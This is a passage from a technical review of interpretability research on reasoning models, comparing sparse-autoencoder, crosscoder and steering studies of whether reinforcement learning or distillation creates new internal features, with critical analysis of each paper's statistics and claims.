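Most of the comparisons so far use two snapshots of a model, one from before further training and one from after. Developers often save checkpoints in between, which researchers can use to see when a latent becomes active and whether it developed from an older one. To do this, they need to identify the same latent at every checkpoint.

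### Why latents can't be matched by number

Latent 500 of one SAE is unrelated to latent 500 of another, even if both SAEs were trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose point out that latents have no inherent order. Shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way doesn't change what the SAE computes. Researchers who train a separate SAE at each checkpoint therefore have to match latents by the similarity of their directions, and many latents have no match.

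The losses could add up over a training run. If every latent independently had the 42% chance of a match seen in Pythia-160M, only about one in 33,000 would survive the 12 comparisons between 13 successive checkpoints. The real share would be much higher, because the same latents tend to reappear each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are more likely to respond to spelling or punctuation. The labels of 39% of unstable latents mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

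Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so selecting for stability might discard a rare new feature.

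### Passing one dictionary along

Another solution is to train an SAE on the first checkpoint and then fine-tune it on each later checkpoint in turn, so that every latent keeps the same index. Xu, Huang and colleagues call this SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). For Pythia-410M, they used 300 million tokens for the first SAE and only 5–15 million for each later one.

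The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, one training step changes an activation by at most

$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \rVert \le \eta\, L\, G$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ limits the size of the gradient, and $L$ measures how strongly activations respond to a change in the weights. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit on the change between them is 1,000 times as large. Reinforcement learning typically uses a low learning rate, which should make it easier to track.

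Xu and colleagues found that during pretraining, latents for single tokens were present from the start, while latents for broader concepts formed gradually. Some latents changed their meaning. One was at first active on "firm" in both "a firm threat" and "the US firm", but by the end it was active only for companies. A latent at the same position in the list can therefore represent different concepts at different checkpoints.

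The latents' directions also kept rotating after their meanings had settled, so a latent that has rotated in a reasoning model may still represent the same concept.

SAE-Track isn't well suited to finding new features. Its list of latents has a fixed length, so a new feature can only get a latent by taking over an existing one, and latents inherited from early checkpoints might leave no room for it. To check whether this affected their results, Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and saw the same overall pattern. This supports the average results, but it doesn't show that any particular latent has the same history in both directions.

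### Pooling all the checkpoints

Researchers can instead train one dictionary on all the checkpoints together. If it is a crosscoder, each latent has a separate direction for each checkpoint. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in pretraining, with more complex ones emerging later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied it to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, but when the checkpoints were further apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and there were more dead latents.

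*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fits such a dictionary to weights instead of activations. The weights come from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token, at 32 checkpoints of each of four models. The results show that a model's output can be misleading about when a feature formed. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are". When the researchers passed the same activation through the final checkpoint's unembedding matrix, "are" scored higher. The activation already carried the information, but the model could not yet express it. In the Pythia models, this matrix reorganised mainly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, so that change can't explain changes during reasoning training. But a reasoning model might also have a feature for doubt long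 before it starts to write "Wait".

The simplest pooled dictionary is an ordinary SAE, which has only one direction per latent, so a change in a latent's activity always refers to the same direction. But a rotation can look like a change in strength. If a concept's direction rotates by 30 degrees, its component along the old direction falls by 13%, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before. With a larger rotation, one latent may fade while another takes over, which would look like an old feature disappearing and a new one appearing. A crosscoder can follow the rotation, but it might also join two different concepts into one latent's history.

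### Fixed-SAE Track

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses a pooled SAE to follow reinforcement learning on mathematics. The main experiment covers 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saved every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer inside an answer tag or a box. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, although the researchers call it the base model.

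They recorded the activation at layer 27, at or next to the end of the model's 28 layers, on the last token of each prompt. They pooled these activations from all the checkpoints and trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents, 32 of them active at a time. They then froze it and applied it to each checkpoint. The drift of latent $f$ is the change in its average value between the first and last checkpoints:

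$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0), \qquad \bar a_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}$$

where $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is the latent's value on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$. Every checkpoint reads the same prompts, so differences in the text can't cause the drift.

Only about ten latents changed substantially. The overlap between the latents active at the start and those active at the end (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.716, which the researchers describe as 28% turnover. If they measured it prompt by prompt, about 5 of the 32 active latents were replaced. The unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539.

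The latents that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that shrank were active on the people, objects and units in the problem, and on connecting text. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened "formatting scaffolds". This category is broad, since an operator or a new step can also be part of the reasoning. The largest latents in 3B and 7B models were also mostly for formatting.

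The researchers describe the drift as gradual, but they also report that about 86% of the total growth came before step 50. If so, most of it happened between the first two checkpoints, and we can learn little about how it happened from the other 11. The size of the drift is also unclear. One table gives 0.060 as the largest drift at layer 27, while another lists drifts between 0.1 and 0.8 for individual latents, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

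### Most of the recovered gain is answer format

To test whether the growing latents matter, the researchers added their directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27. They scored the model's answers in three ways. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers in the required wrapper, lenient accuracy counts all correct answers, and the tag rate is the share of answers that use the wrapper, whether or not they are correct.

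| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At strength 10, steering did at least as well as reinforcement learning on all three scores, but most of the gain in strict accuracy under both methods came from format. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. If the steered model had solved the same 27.5% of problems as before and used the wrapper 60% of the time, its strict accuracy would have been about 16.5%. The format alone therefore accounts for about 11.5 of the 14.2 points gained by steering and, by the same calculation, about 10 of the 12.5 points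 gained by reinforcement learning.

The rest may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case the rise in lenient accuracy from 27.5% to 33.3% would be seven more correct answers. The 95% confidence intervals, 20–36% and 26–42%, overlap widely. The researchers also chose the best steering strength from the same results. They state in the abstract that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but that figure is not in any of their tables.

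Prompting gives similar results on easy problems. Under a different scoring protocol, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%. The RL-trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL-trained model reached 61.4%. Showing the model what an answer should look like therefore does not always match the gains from training.

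Longer training improved accuracy as well as format. The researchers found that the run had levelled off because its learning rate was falling. When they continued it for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% and the tag rate reached 98.3%.

### Arithmetic latents that can't simply be switched on

The researchers also looked for latents involved in the calculation itself. They chose those that met four criteria, including high activity on the starting model's rare correct solutions and on difficult problems. Removing this group from the RL-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a group of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than one point. The researchers saw almost no change on tests of logic or general knowledge when they removed the arithmetic latents, so these latents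 seem specific to arithmetic.

Adding these latents to the starting model raised accuracy by 6 points in the best version, which held them at a chosen value. Reinforcement learning raised it by about 34 points in the same analysis. In the RL-trained model the latents stayed active throughout a solution, while in the starting model their activity faded. This looks more like the model using an old feature at new times than learning a new direction. The researchers suggest that the latents are part of a computation the model has to sustain, which holding them at a fixed value can't reproduce.

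The injection may have failed for a simpler reason. Layer 27 is so close to the output that the model has little computation left in which to use the added information on that token. Latents there may mostly carry the results of arithmetic done in earlier layers. If so, removing them would cause errors, but adding the same directions everywhere would not supply the right numbers.

### Problems the starting model could already solve

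The researchers then used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to test whether reinforcement learning had made new problems solvable. They selected 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. They then let the model from before reinforcement learning try each problem 64 times.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
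|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, so training made success on them more likely, not newly possible. This is good evidence about easy problems, but with a sample of only 29, the untrained model could still fail to solve as many as about 10% of such problems within 64 attempts. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. And a model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 has a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts.

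These results are about outputs, so they don't show whether the model gained a new feature. A model that could already solve a problem occasionally can learn to represent something new and use it to solve that problem more reliably.

### What Fixed-SAE Track could miss

The most serious limitation is that the drift is measured on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. We would not expect a latent for noticing a mistake or abandoning an approach to be active there, even if it became important later in the solution. The drift therefore mainly measures how the model prepares to begin its answer, where formatting probably matters.

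The researchers labeled each latent by looking at where it was active in the generated text, although they had trained the SAE only on the ends of prompts. They don't report the SAE's unexplained variance on generated text, which could be higher than 0.52.

Even on the tokens it was trained on, the SAE leaves about half of the variance unexplained, and a new feature could be in that half. The small rise from 0.521 to 0.539 doesn't exclude this. The dictionary was trained on every checkpoint, so it could adapt to the later ones, unlike the frozen base-model dictionary in a reuse test. Pooling the checkpoints also makes the SAE more likely to miss late features, because a feature that exists only at the last of 13 checkpoints is a thirteenth as frequent in the pooled data as it is at that checkpoint.

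The exact latents also depend on the dictionary. The researchers trained several types of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions that grew most. Among the sparse types, the average best match had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose require for a match. The general pattern of more formatting and less problem content still held for every type.

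The run was also short, and the model is small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of "wait" rose most sharply after step 8,000, while this run ended at step 600. The result is reasonable evidence that brief reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing features, but the finding may not apply to models that learn to reason at length.

The paper includes no direct test for new features. In the abstract and introduction, the researchers announce a synthetic benchmark whose features are known in advance, designed to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but the paper doesn't describe how the benchmark works or report any results from it. It also doesn't list any latents that were inactive in the starting model and active later, which would be an obvious place to look for new features.

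### Easy and hard training problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) follows latents in the generated solutions instead. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Before training, they ran the model eight times on each problem and called the problem easy if all eight attempts succeeded, hard if none did and medium otherwise. They then trained a separate model on each group.

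Their dictionary is a temporal SAE with 24,576 latents. It reserves some latents for content that lasts over several tokens, and an extra loss term makes the values of these latents more similar on neighbouring tokens than in different texts. The researchers trained it on layer 16 of a model that had finished 58 steps of reinforcement learning on all the problems, then froze it and applied it to earlier checkpoints and to the other models. A dictionary trained this late is better suited to finding new features than one trained before reinforcement learning, but it could still miss features that only the easy, medium or hard run produced.

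At each checkpoint, they calculated ReasonScore, which Galichin and colleagues developed to find latents active around reasoning words. They counted a latent as unique to one group of problems if its score rose strongly in that run but rose much less, stayed flat or fell in the other two.

| Training problems | Average on five benchmarks | Latents unique to the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | – |
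| Easy | 33.6% | 5 |
| Medium | 38.1% | 4 |
| Hard | 31.9% | 35 |

The researchers infer that hard problems can bring out new features associated with reasoning. The counts only weakly support this, because if easy and medium problems change the model in similar ways, few latents can be unique to either, however many they share. The researchers also don't report how many "unique" latents would appear if they trained twice on the same problems with different random seeds. They interpret five of the 35, including one that promotes words such as "implies" and another that promotes "assume", and consider the rest most likely statistical artifacts.

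Hard problems also suppressed the most existing reasoning latents. Runs on individual problems suggest why training on hard problems can do harm. In one run on a geometry problem, the model earned rewards for giving the correct answer without any working. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

The researchers' strongest claim is about 13 latents in the run on all problems whose ReasonScores rose from near zero at the first few checkpoints to clearly positive by the end. One was active on "The final answer is", another on "we can write", and a third on the first words of a list of steps. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created reasoning behaviors that the base model did not have.

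A latent can be active and still have a ReasonScore near zero. Suppose that a latent accounts for 0.10% of the activity near reasoning words and 0.08% elsewhere, and that the factor for responding evenly to different words is 0.8. Its score is then 0.8 × 0.10% − 0.08% = 0. The researchers write that none of the 13 was appreciably active early on, but their curves show only ReasonScores.

The phrases also make the claim doubtful. "The final answer is" and "we can write" are ordinary mathematical English, which a model specialised in mathematics had almost certainly seen before. Reinforcement learning may simply have made the model write them more often, as Fixed-SAE Track would suggest. The researchers could check whether the 13 latents were silent before reinforcement learning by running the earlier model on solutions written at step 58 and plotting the latents' raw activity.

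## Intervention experiments: what the base model already has

A dictionary can lack a direction that the model has, so comparing dictionaries can't show whether a reasoning behavior is new. Researchers can instead try to produce the behavior from parts of the base model. One group used a single direction from a base model to steer the distilled model. Another trained a few directions in each of several base models and measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage these could reproduce.

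### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers ran both models on these answers and computed one direction for each model:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{back}} - \bar a_{\text{all}}$$

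Here $\bar a_{\text{back}}$ is the average activation shortly before a backtracking sentence, and $\bar a_{\text{all}}$ is the average over the whole set. This method needs no dictionary. It worked best at layer 10 of 32, with activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Those tokens are usually at the start of the previous sentence, so the direction can't simply reflect the word "Wait", which the model had not yet written.

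Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack far more, about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation gave a new use to a direction already in the base model.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above the value for random directions in a space of this size, which is below 0.02. About 45% of each direction's squared length is still unshared. Both models were also given the same text, and one is derived from the other, so directions for other kinds of sentence might be just as similar. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

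The steering experiments have better controls. The researchers tried adding the average activation, adding random noise, amplifying the existing activation, and steering with directions for deduction and for setting up a problem. All had a smaller effect than the backtracking direction. But noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often in otherwise coherent text, so part of the backtracking direction's effect may be a general response to disturbance.

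The direction also doesn't work by promoting the word itself. When the researchers projected it onto the vocabulary, it did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favour those words, but steered the model less effectively.

What the direction represents is unclear. It is active across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive or continues without backtracking when it is active. Steering with it at low strengths has little effect. Ward and colleagues therefore think that it is only one of several components that together trigger backtracking, and they present the result as an existence proof from a single model.

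Their measure of backtracking was also rough, since it counted the words "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the two highest strengths tested in this check. The researchers' own reading put the figure at about 83%. Some of the increase under steering may still be extra hesitation words without any change of approach.

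If the conclusion is right, a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B could represent this direction without a new latent, but a label based on the base model's behavior wouldn't mention backtracking. The base model may also have failed to respond simply because it wasn't writing in the right style for the direction to have an effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that another base model reasoned much better after opening with "Okay". Steering Llama-3.1-8B partway through one of the distilled model's answers would test this explanation.

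### Sorting sentences into a few categories

Venhoff and colleagues began by listing the reasoning behaviors of nine reasoning models. They took about 430,000 sentences from the models' responses to exam questions in many subjects and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained TopK SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 latents, three of which could be active per sentence. With so few latents, each must cover a common type of sentence, so the SAE works more like a method for sorting sentences than an ordinary feature dictionary.

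A language model named each category from example sentences. Another model scored how reliably it could sort sentences using the names, how well the sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. Improvement in these scores slowed at 10–20 categories, and the researchers chose between 5 and 15 for each model they studied.

The categories differ between the two kinds of training. Each of the three smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero models has ten, all ordinary parts of a written solution, such as "Listing Given Data" and "Answer Declaration". None covers doubt, checking or changing course. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has "Reevaluation Signals" (one example is "Wait, but wait."), "Acknowledging Uncertainty" and "Validating reasoning steps". A base model's training data presumably includes many textbook solutions, so we should expect the model to have more of what the RL-trained models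 need than of what the distilled model needs.

To check stability, the researchers retrained a 15-latent SAE for the 7B RL-trained model five times with different random seeds. On average, 93.3% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a large SAE. But the researchers report in an appendix that similarities between latents of the same small SAE were consistently near 1. If that holds for this SAE, a threshold of 0.7 is easy to pass, because a latent could match almost any other. The tested SAE was also trained on a different layer from the SAE that produced the model's published list of ten categories.

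A person also wrote names for the 15 categories without seeing the language model's names. Eight matched, six matched partly and one didn't, which the researchers summarise as agreement on 14 of 15. In the partial matches, the person tended to name the subject matter, while the language model named the type of reasoning. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where the language model had "Applying Known Formulas". Some categories may therefore be partly about topics.

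### Building the hybrid model

For each category, Venhoff and colleagues trained one steering vector in the base model. The reasoning model answered about 9,800 questions, and the base model read the answers and predicted every next token. Wherever its top prediction differed from what the reasoning model had written, the SAE assigned a category $c$. Training then adjusted that category's vector $V_c$ so that the base model, with its activation changed to

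$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\,V_c$$

would predict the reasoning model's token. A small network supplies the strength $\alpha$. The base model's own weights stay frozen, and the vector enters a little over a third of the way through its layers.

The vectors then go into a hybrid model, which writes each token as follows:

1. The base model and the reasoning model both predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
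3. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active category. The hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses the token.

In one published example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ if $|ax^2 + bx + c| \le 1$ whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. The hybrid, guided by the RL-trained 32B model, first arrived at 1, output that this seemed too low, and then found $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, which gives the correct answer of 17. It steered about 12% of the tokens, using six categories, none of them for checking. So the base model apparently checked its result without a vector for checking, at least in this hand-picked case.

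### Results for nine pairs of models

The main measure is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

The table averages it over GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 more problems from the collection behind MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
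|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | −3% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 19% | 13–15% |
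| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 20% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 20% | 22–29% |

The average is 76% for the RL-trained models and about 8.5% for the four purely distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models in their abstract, but that figure is right only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled.

A high recovery percentage can also reflect a small gain. The 0.5B model scored only 9 points above its base on MATH-500, so recovering nearly all of that gap required a gain of no more than 9 points. The comparison at 32B is much more informative because all three reasoning models share a base model and reach similar scores. On MATH-500, the base model scored 61% and the reasoning models scored 96–98%. The hybrid guided by the RL-trained model scored 82%, while the hybrids guided by the distilled model and by QwQ-32B both scored 66%.

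The researchers also removed parts of the method for the 1.5B and 32B RL-trained pairs. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the 1.5B pair.

| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered on GSM8K and MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% in both pairs |
| Random category at each steered token | 20–28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
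| Steering at random tokens | −8% and 28% |

So the RL-trained hybrids depend on the trained vectors, the right category and, especially in the smaller pair, the right timing. But with random categories they still recovered 20–28%, at least as much as the best distilled hybrids recovered with all three. The researchers didn't repeat these tests on a distilled pair, so we don't know whether the 20% recovered there depends on choosing the right category.

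### Does reinforcement learning only teach timing?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that its base model already has. Results from a different method also suggest that RL changes relatively few decisions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions. Next-token probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of token positions for one version and 98% for the other. The team then had the base model write answers, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two differed strongly. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the level of the weaker RL-trained version. For the stronger version, replacing about 8% was enough to reach 44%. Replacing 5–10% of the tokens in the RL-trained models'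 answers with the base model's choices removed the gains. Even where the models differed strongly, the RL-trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

In both experiments, the RL-trained model runs alongside the base model throughout. In the hybrid, it selects which tokens to steer and the category to use for each, and the vectors were also trained on its answers. The results therefore don't show that the base model could reason this well on its own.

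The steering vectors were fixed in advance on other problems, so there is no obvious way for them to encode a particular answer. This is a better argument than the one Venhoff and colleagues make, that so few interventions can't carry enough information to dictate correct answers. Theirs isn't quite right, because steering 12% of a 300-token solution means 36 choices, and choosing from ten categories each time could convey about 120 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only 10.

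A harder problem for the emphasis on timing is that models can make similar gains without any timing signal. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and used reinforcement learning to train just one vector per layer, which they added at every token. Accuracy on school and competition mathematics was never more than 7 points below that of full reinforcement learning, and was sometimes higher. Because each vector is constant, it contains no information about when to do anything. If it is enough to produce these gains, the base model must already have much of the timing too.

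However, these gains may come largely from better answer formatting. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.6% on GSM8K in that study, which rewarded only boxed answers, but scored 52% in Venhoff and colleagues' more lenient test. The researchers who required boxed answers also acknowledge assuming that a vector can only amplify existing features. The hybrid experiment relies on the same assumption, which could be wrong because a trained vector might push the base model's activations to values they never normally take.

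Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed over half of the gap to full reinforcement learning. The vector worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10–11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gap to full reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

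In the hybrid experiments, Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare question-and-answer prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. With a better prompt, a base model would start from a higher score, and some of the gap that the hybrid recovers would disappear. Comparing the hybrid with a base model given a few worked examples would show how much of it remains.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that reinforcement learning needs to add very little in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to 83%. On six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters with reinforcement learning achieved 87% of the gain from full reinforcement learning. With the mathematics version of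 the model, it achieved only about 29% of the gain, so the result depends heavily on what the starting model can already do.

This evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where base models have seen many worked solutions. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories lean towards mathematics and would be hard to test in other subjects. We can also learn little about backtracking from the hybrid results, because the smaller RL-trained models have no category for it.

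### Does distillation add mechanisms?

The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. In a plain-language summary, Venhoff and colleagues say it means that imitation taught the models new skills. In the paper, they are more cautious and acknowledge that their method of training the vectors may have been inadequate.

Some details suggest that it did. In the hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the SAE assigned 82% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers". Most of the important decisions in a solution are unlikely to be about restating the problem. The SAE had learned from whole-sentence averages, but the hybrid applied it to single tokens, so it may have misclassified them. The other distilled hybrids used a wider range of categories, so this mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

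Differences in style are another possible cause. The vectors for RL-trained models reached a much lower training loss, which the researchers treat as separate evidence that the base model has the relevant mechanisms. But the loss measures how well the base model predicts the reasoning model's exact tokens. An RL-trained model writes much like its base, while a distilled model has learned R1's informal style, with openings such as "Okay, so I need to figure out". Much of the effect of a distilled model's vector might go toward producing that style.

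The limit of 2,048 tokens for every model could also put distilled hybrids at a disadvantage, because a hybrid that starts reasoning in R1's roundabout way may run out of tokens. But the distilled models themselves scored 93–98% on MATH-500 under the same limit, so the limit was not a serious problem for them.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the most revealing case because both groups studied it. The hybrid recovered none of the distilled model's advantage, yet Ward and colleagues found that the base model already has a direction that triggers backtracking in the distilled model. These results are compatible, because steering the base model failed in both studies. If distillation changed how later layers respond to an existing direction, steering the base model along that direction would not make it backtrack, and recovery would be low. Venhoff and colleagues would count this as a new mechanism,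 even though the base model already had the feature at the steered layer.

Distillation may not require a very large change either. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-1 adapter on R1's solutions and recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning. The adapter's trainable parameters amounted to less than 0.03% of the model's parameter count. For a 32B model, that could still be nearly 10 million parameters, far more than the 13 that sufficed for reinforcement learning on an easier task. An adapter of that size can create new directions, so the result limits the size of the change but doesn't show that the base model already had everything in it.

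Comparisons of model outputs also suggest that reinforcement learning and distillation have different effects. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models in both ways on the same dataset. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt more, while distillation gave a larger increase in the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. We would expect this if reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable and distillation added new ones. But distilled models might also succeed more often over many attempts because their attempts are more varied. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models solve more problems than their base models by trying more, and more diverse, solutions, even though each one is less likely to succeed. Their reasoning is usually structured more like the teacher's than the base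 model's.

The models in the hybrid experiment also differed in their training data, which could explain some of the contrast. Shi, Han and colleagues trained both kinds of model on identical data, and their crosscoders still found more model-specific latents after imitation. Imitation also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of everyday knowledge from 78% to 30%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76%. Baek and Tegmark's latents for self-reflection came from distilled models too, though some may be artifacts.

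There is fairly strong evidence that imitation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. The evidence that imitation adds new features is much weaker, because a new style, new roles for old directions and poorly trained vectors would all lower recovery even without new features.

### Which reasoning models need a new dictionary

Based on these results, the base model's dictionary should still describe most activations in a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from that base model. The few direct measurements are consistent with this. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the most common latents stayed common, and in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* the unexplained variance barely rose. It therefore makes sense to keep the old dictionary and focus on checking when its latents are active and what effect they now have. But both training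 runs were short, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that the latents kept changing during reinforcement learning, while those from imitation settled early, so a long run would need repeated checks.

Distilled models are more likely to need a new dictionary, or at least additional latents. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning shifted activations more than reinforcement learning did, especially on text unrelated to reasoning. Such a shift could make an old dictionary fit badly even without new features. The need should be greatest for small base models, where the hybrid recovered nothing, and for teachers that differ a lot from the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the point about teachers, finding that solutions written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which comes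 from the same family as the teacher. If QwQ-32B is typical, models that combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning belong with the distilled ones.

These predictions could fail, because steering and reconstruction test different things. If the changes are in later layers, a hybrid can recover little even when the old dictionary reconstructs every activation well. To test the predictions directly, researchers could train one dictionary on Qwen2.5-32B with both general and reasoning text, then measure its unexplained variance on the base model and its three descendants, using the same transcripts. If unexplained variance rises much more for the distilled model and QwQ-32B than for the RL-trained model, the first two need new latents. If it hardly rises for any of them, relabelling the old latents may be enough.

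## Finding and naming concepts that nobody listed in advance

A new dictionary for a distilled model may have tens of thousands of latents, all unnamed. If researchers look only for behaviors they already associate with reasoning, such as backtracking and checking, they will miss anything unexpected. They can instead pick out interesting latents first and name them afterwards. This can work well for unexpected concepts that are easy to describe, but it is much harder when people have no word for the concept.

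### Why sparse autoencoders suit this task

Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs did badly. The first compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an SAE's latents did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In the second, simple methods such as prompting beat an SAE at both detecting concepts and steering the model.

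In both evaluations, the researchers chose the concepts in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that other methods have the advantage in such tests, partly because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. But a classifier needs labelled examples, so it can't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, while an SAE gives them a list of candidates to search.

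In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. Researchers can then label the headlines for each described concept without using the latent, so an unreliable latent does little harm. Claims about a reasoning model's features lack this safeguard, because labeling transcripts for self-correction would show that the model corrects itself, but not that it represents self-correction internally.

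Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, even if it is as ordinary as surprise. Their examples are therefore not evidence that SAEs find concepts that humans have no words for.

### Choosing candidates without a list

Researchers still need a criterion for choosing latents, but it can't name the concept. In a reasoning model, they might choose the latents that pass Latent Scaling or those that first become active during training.

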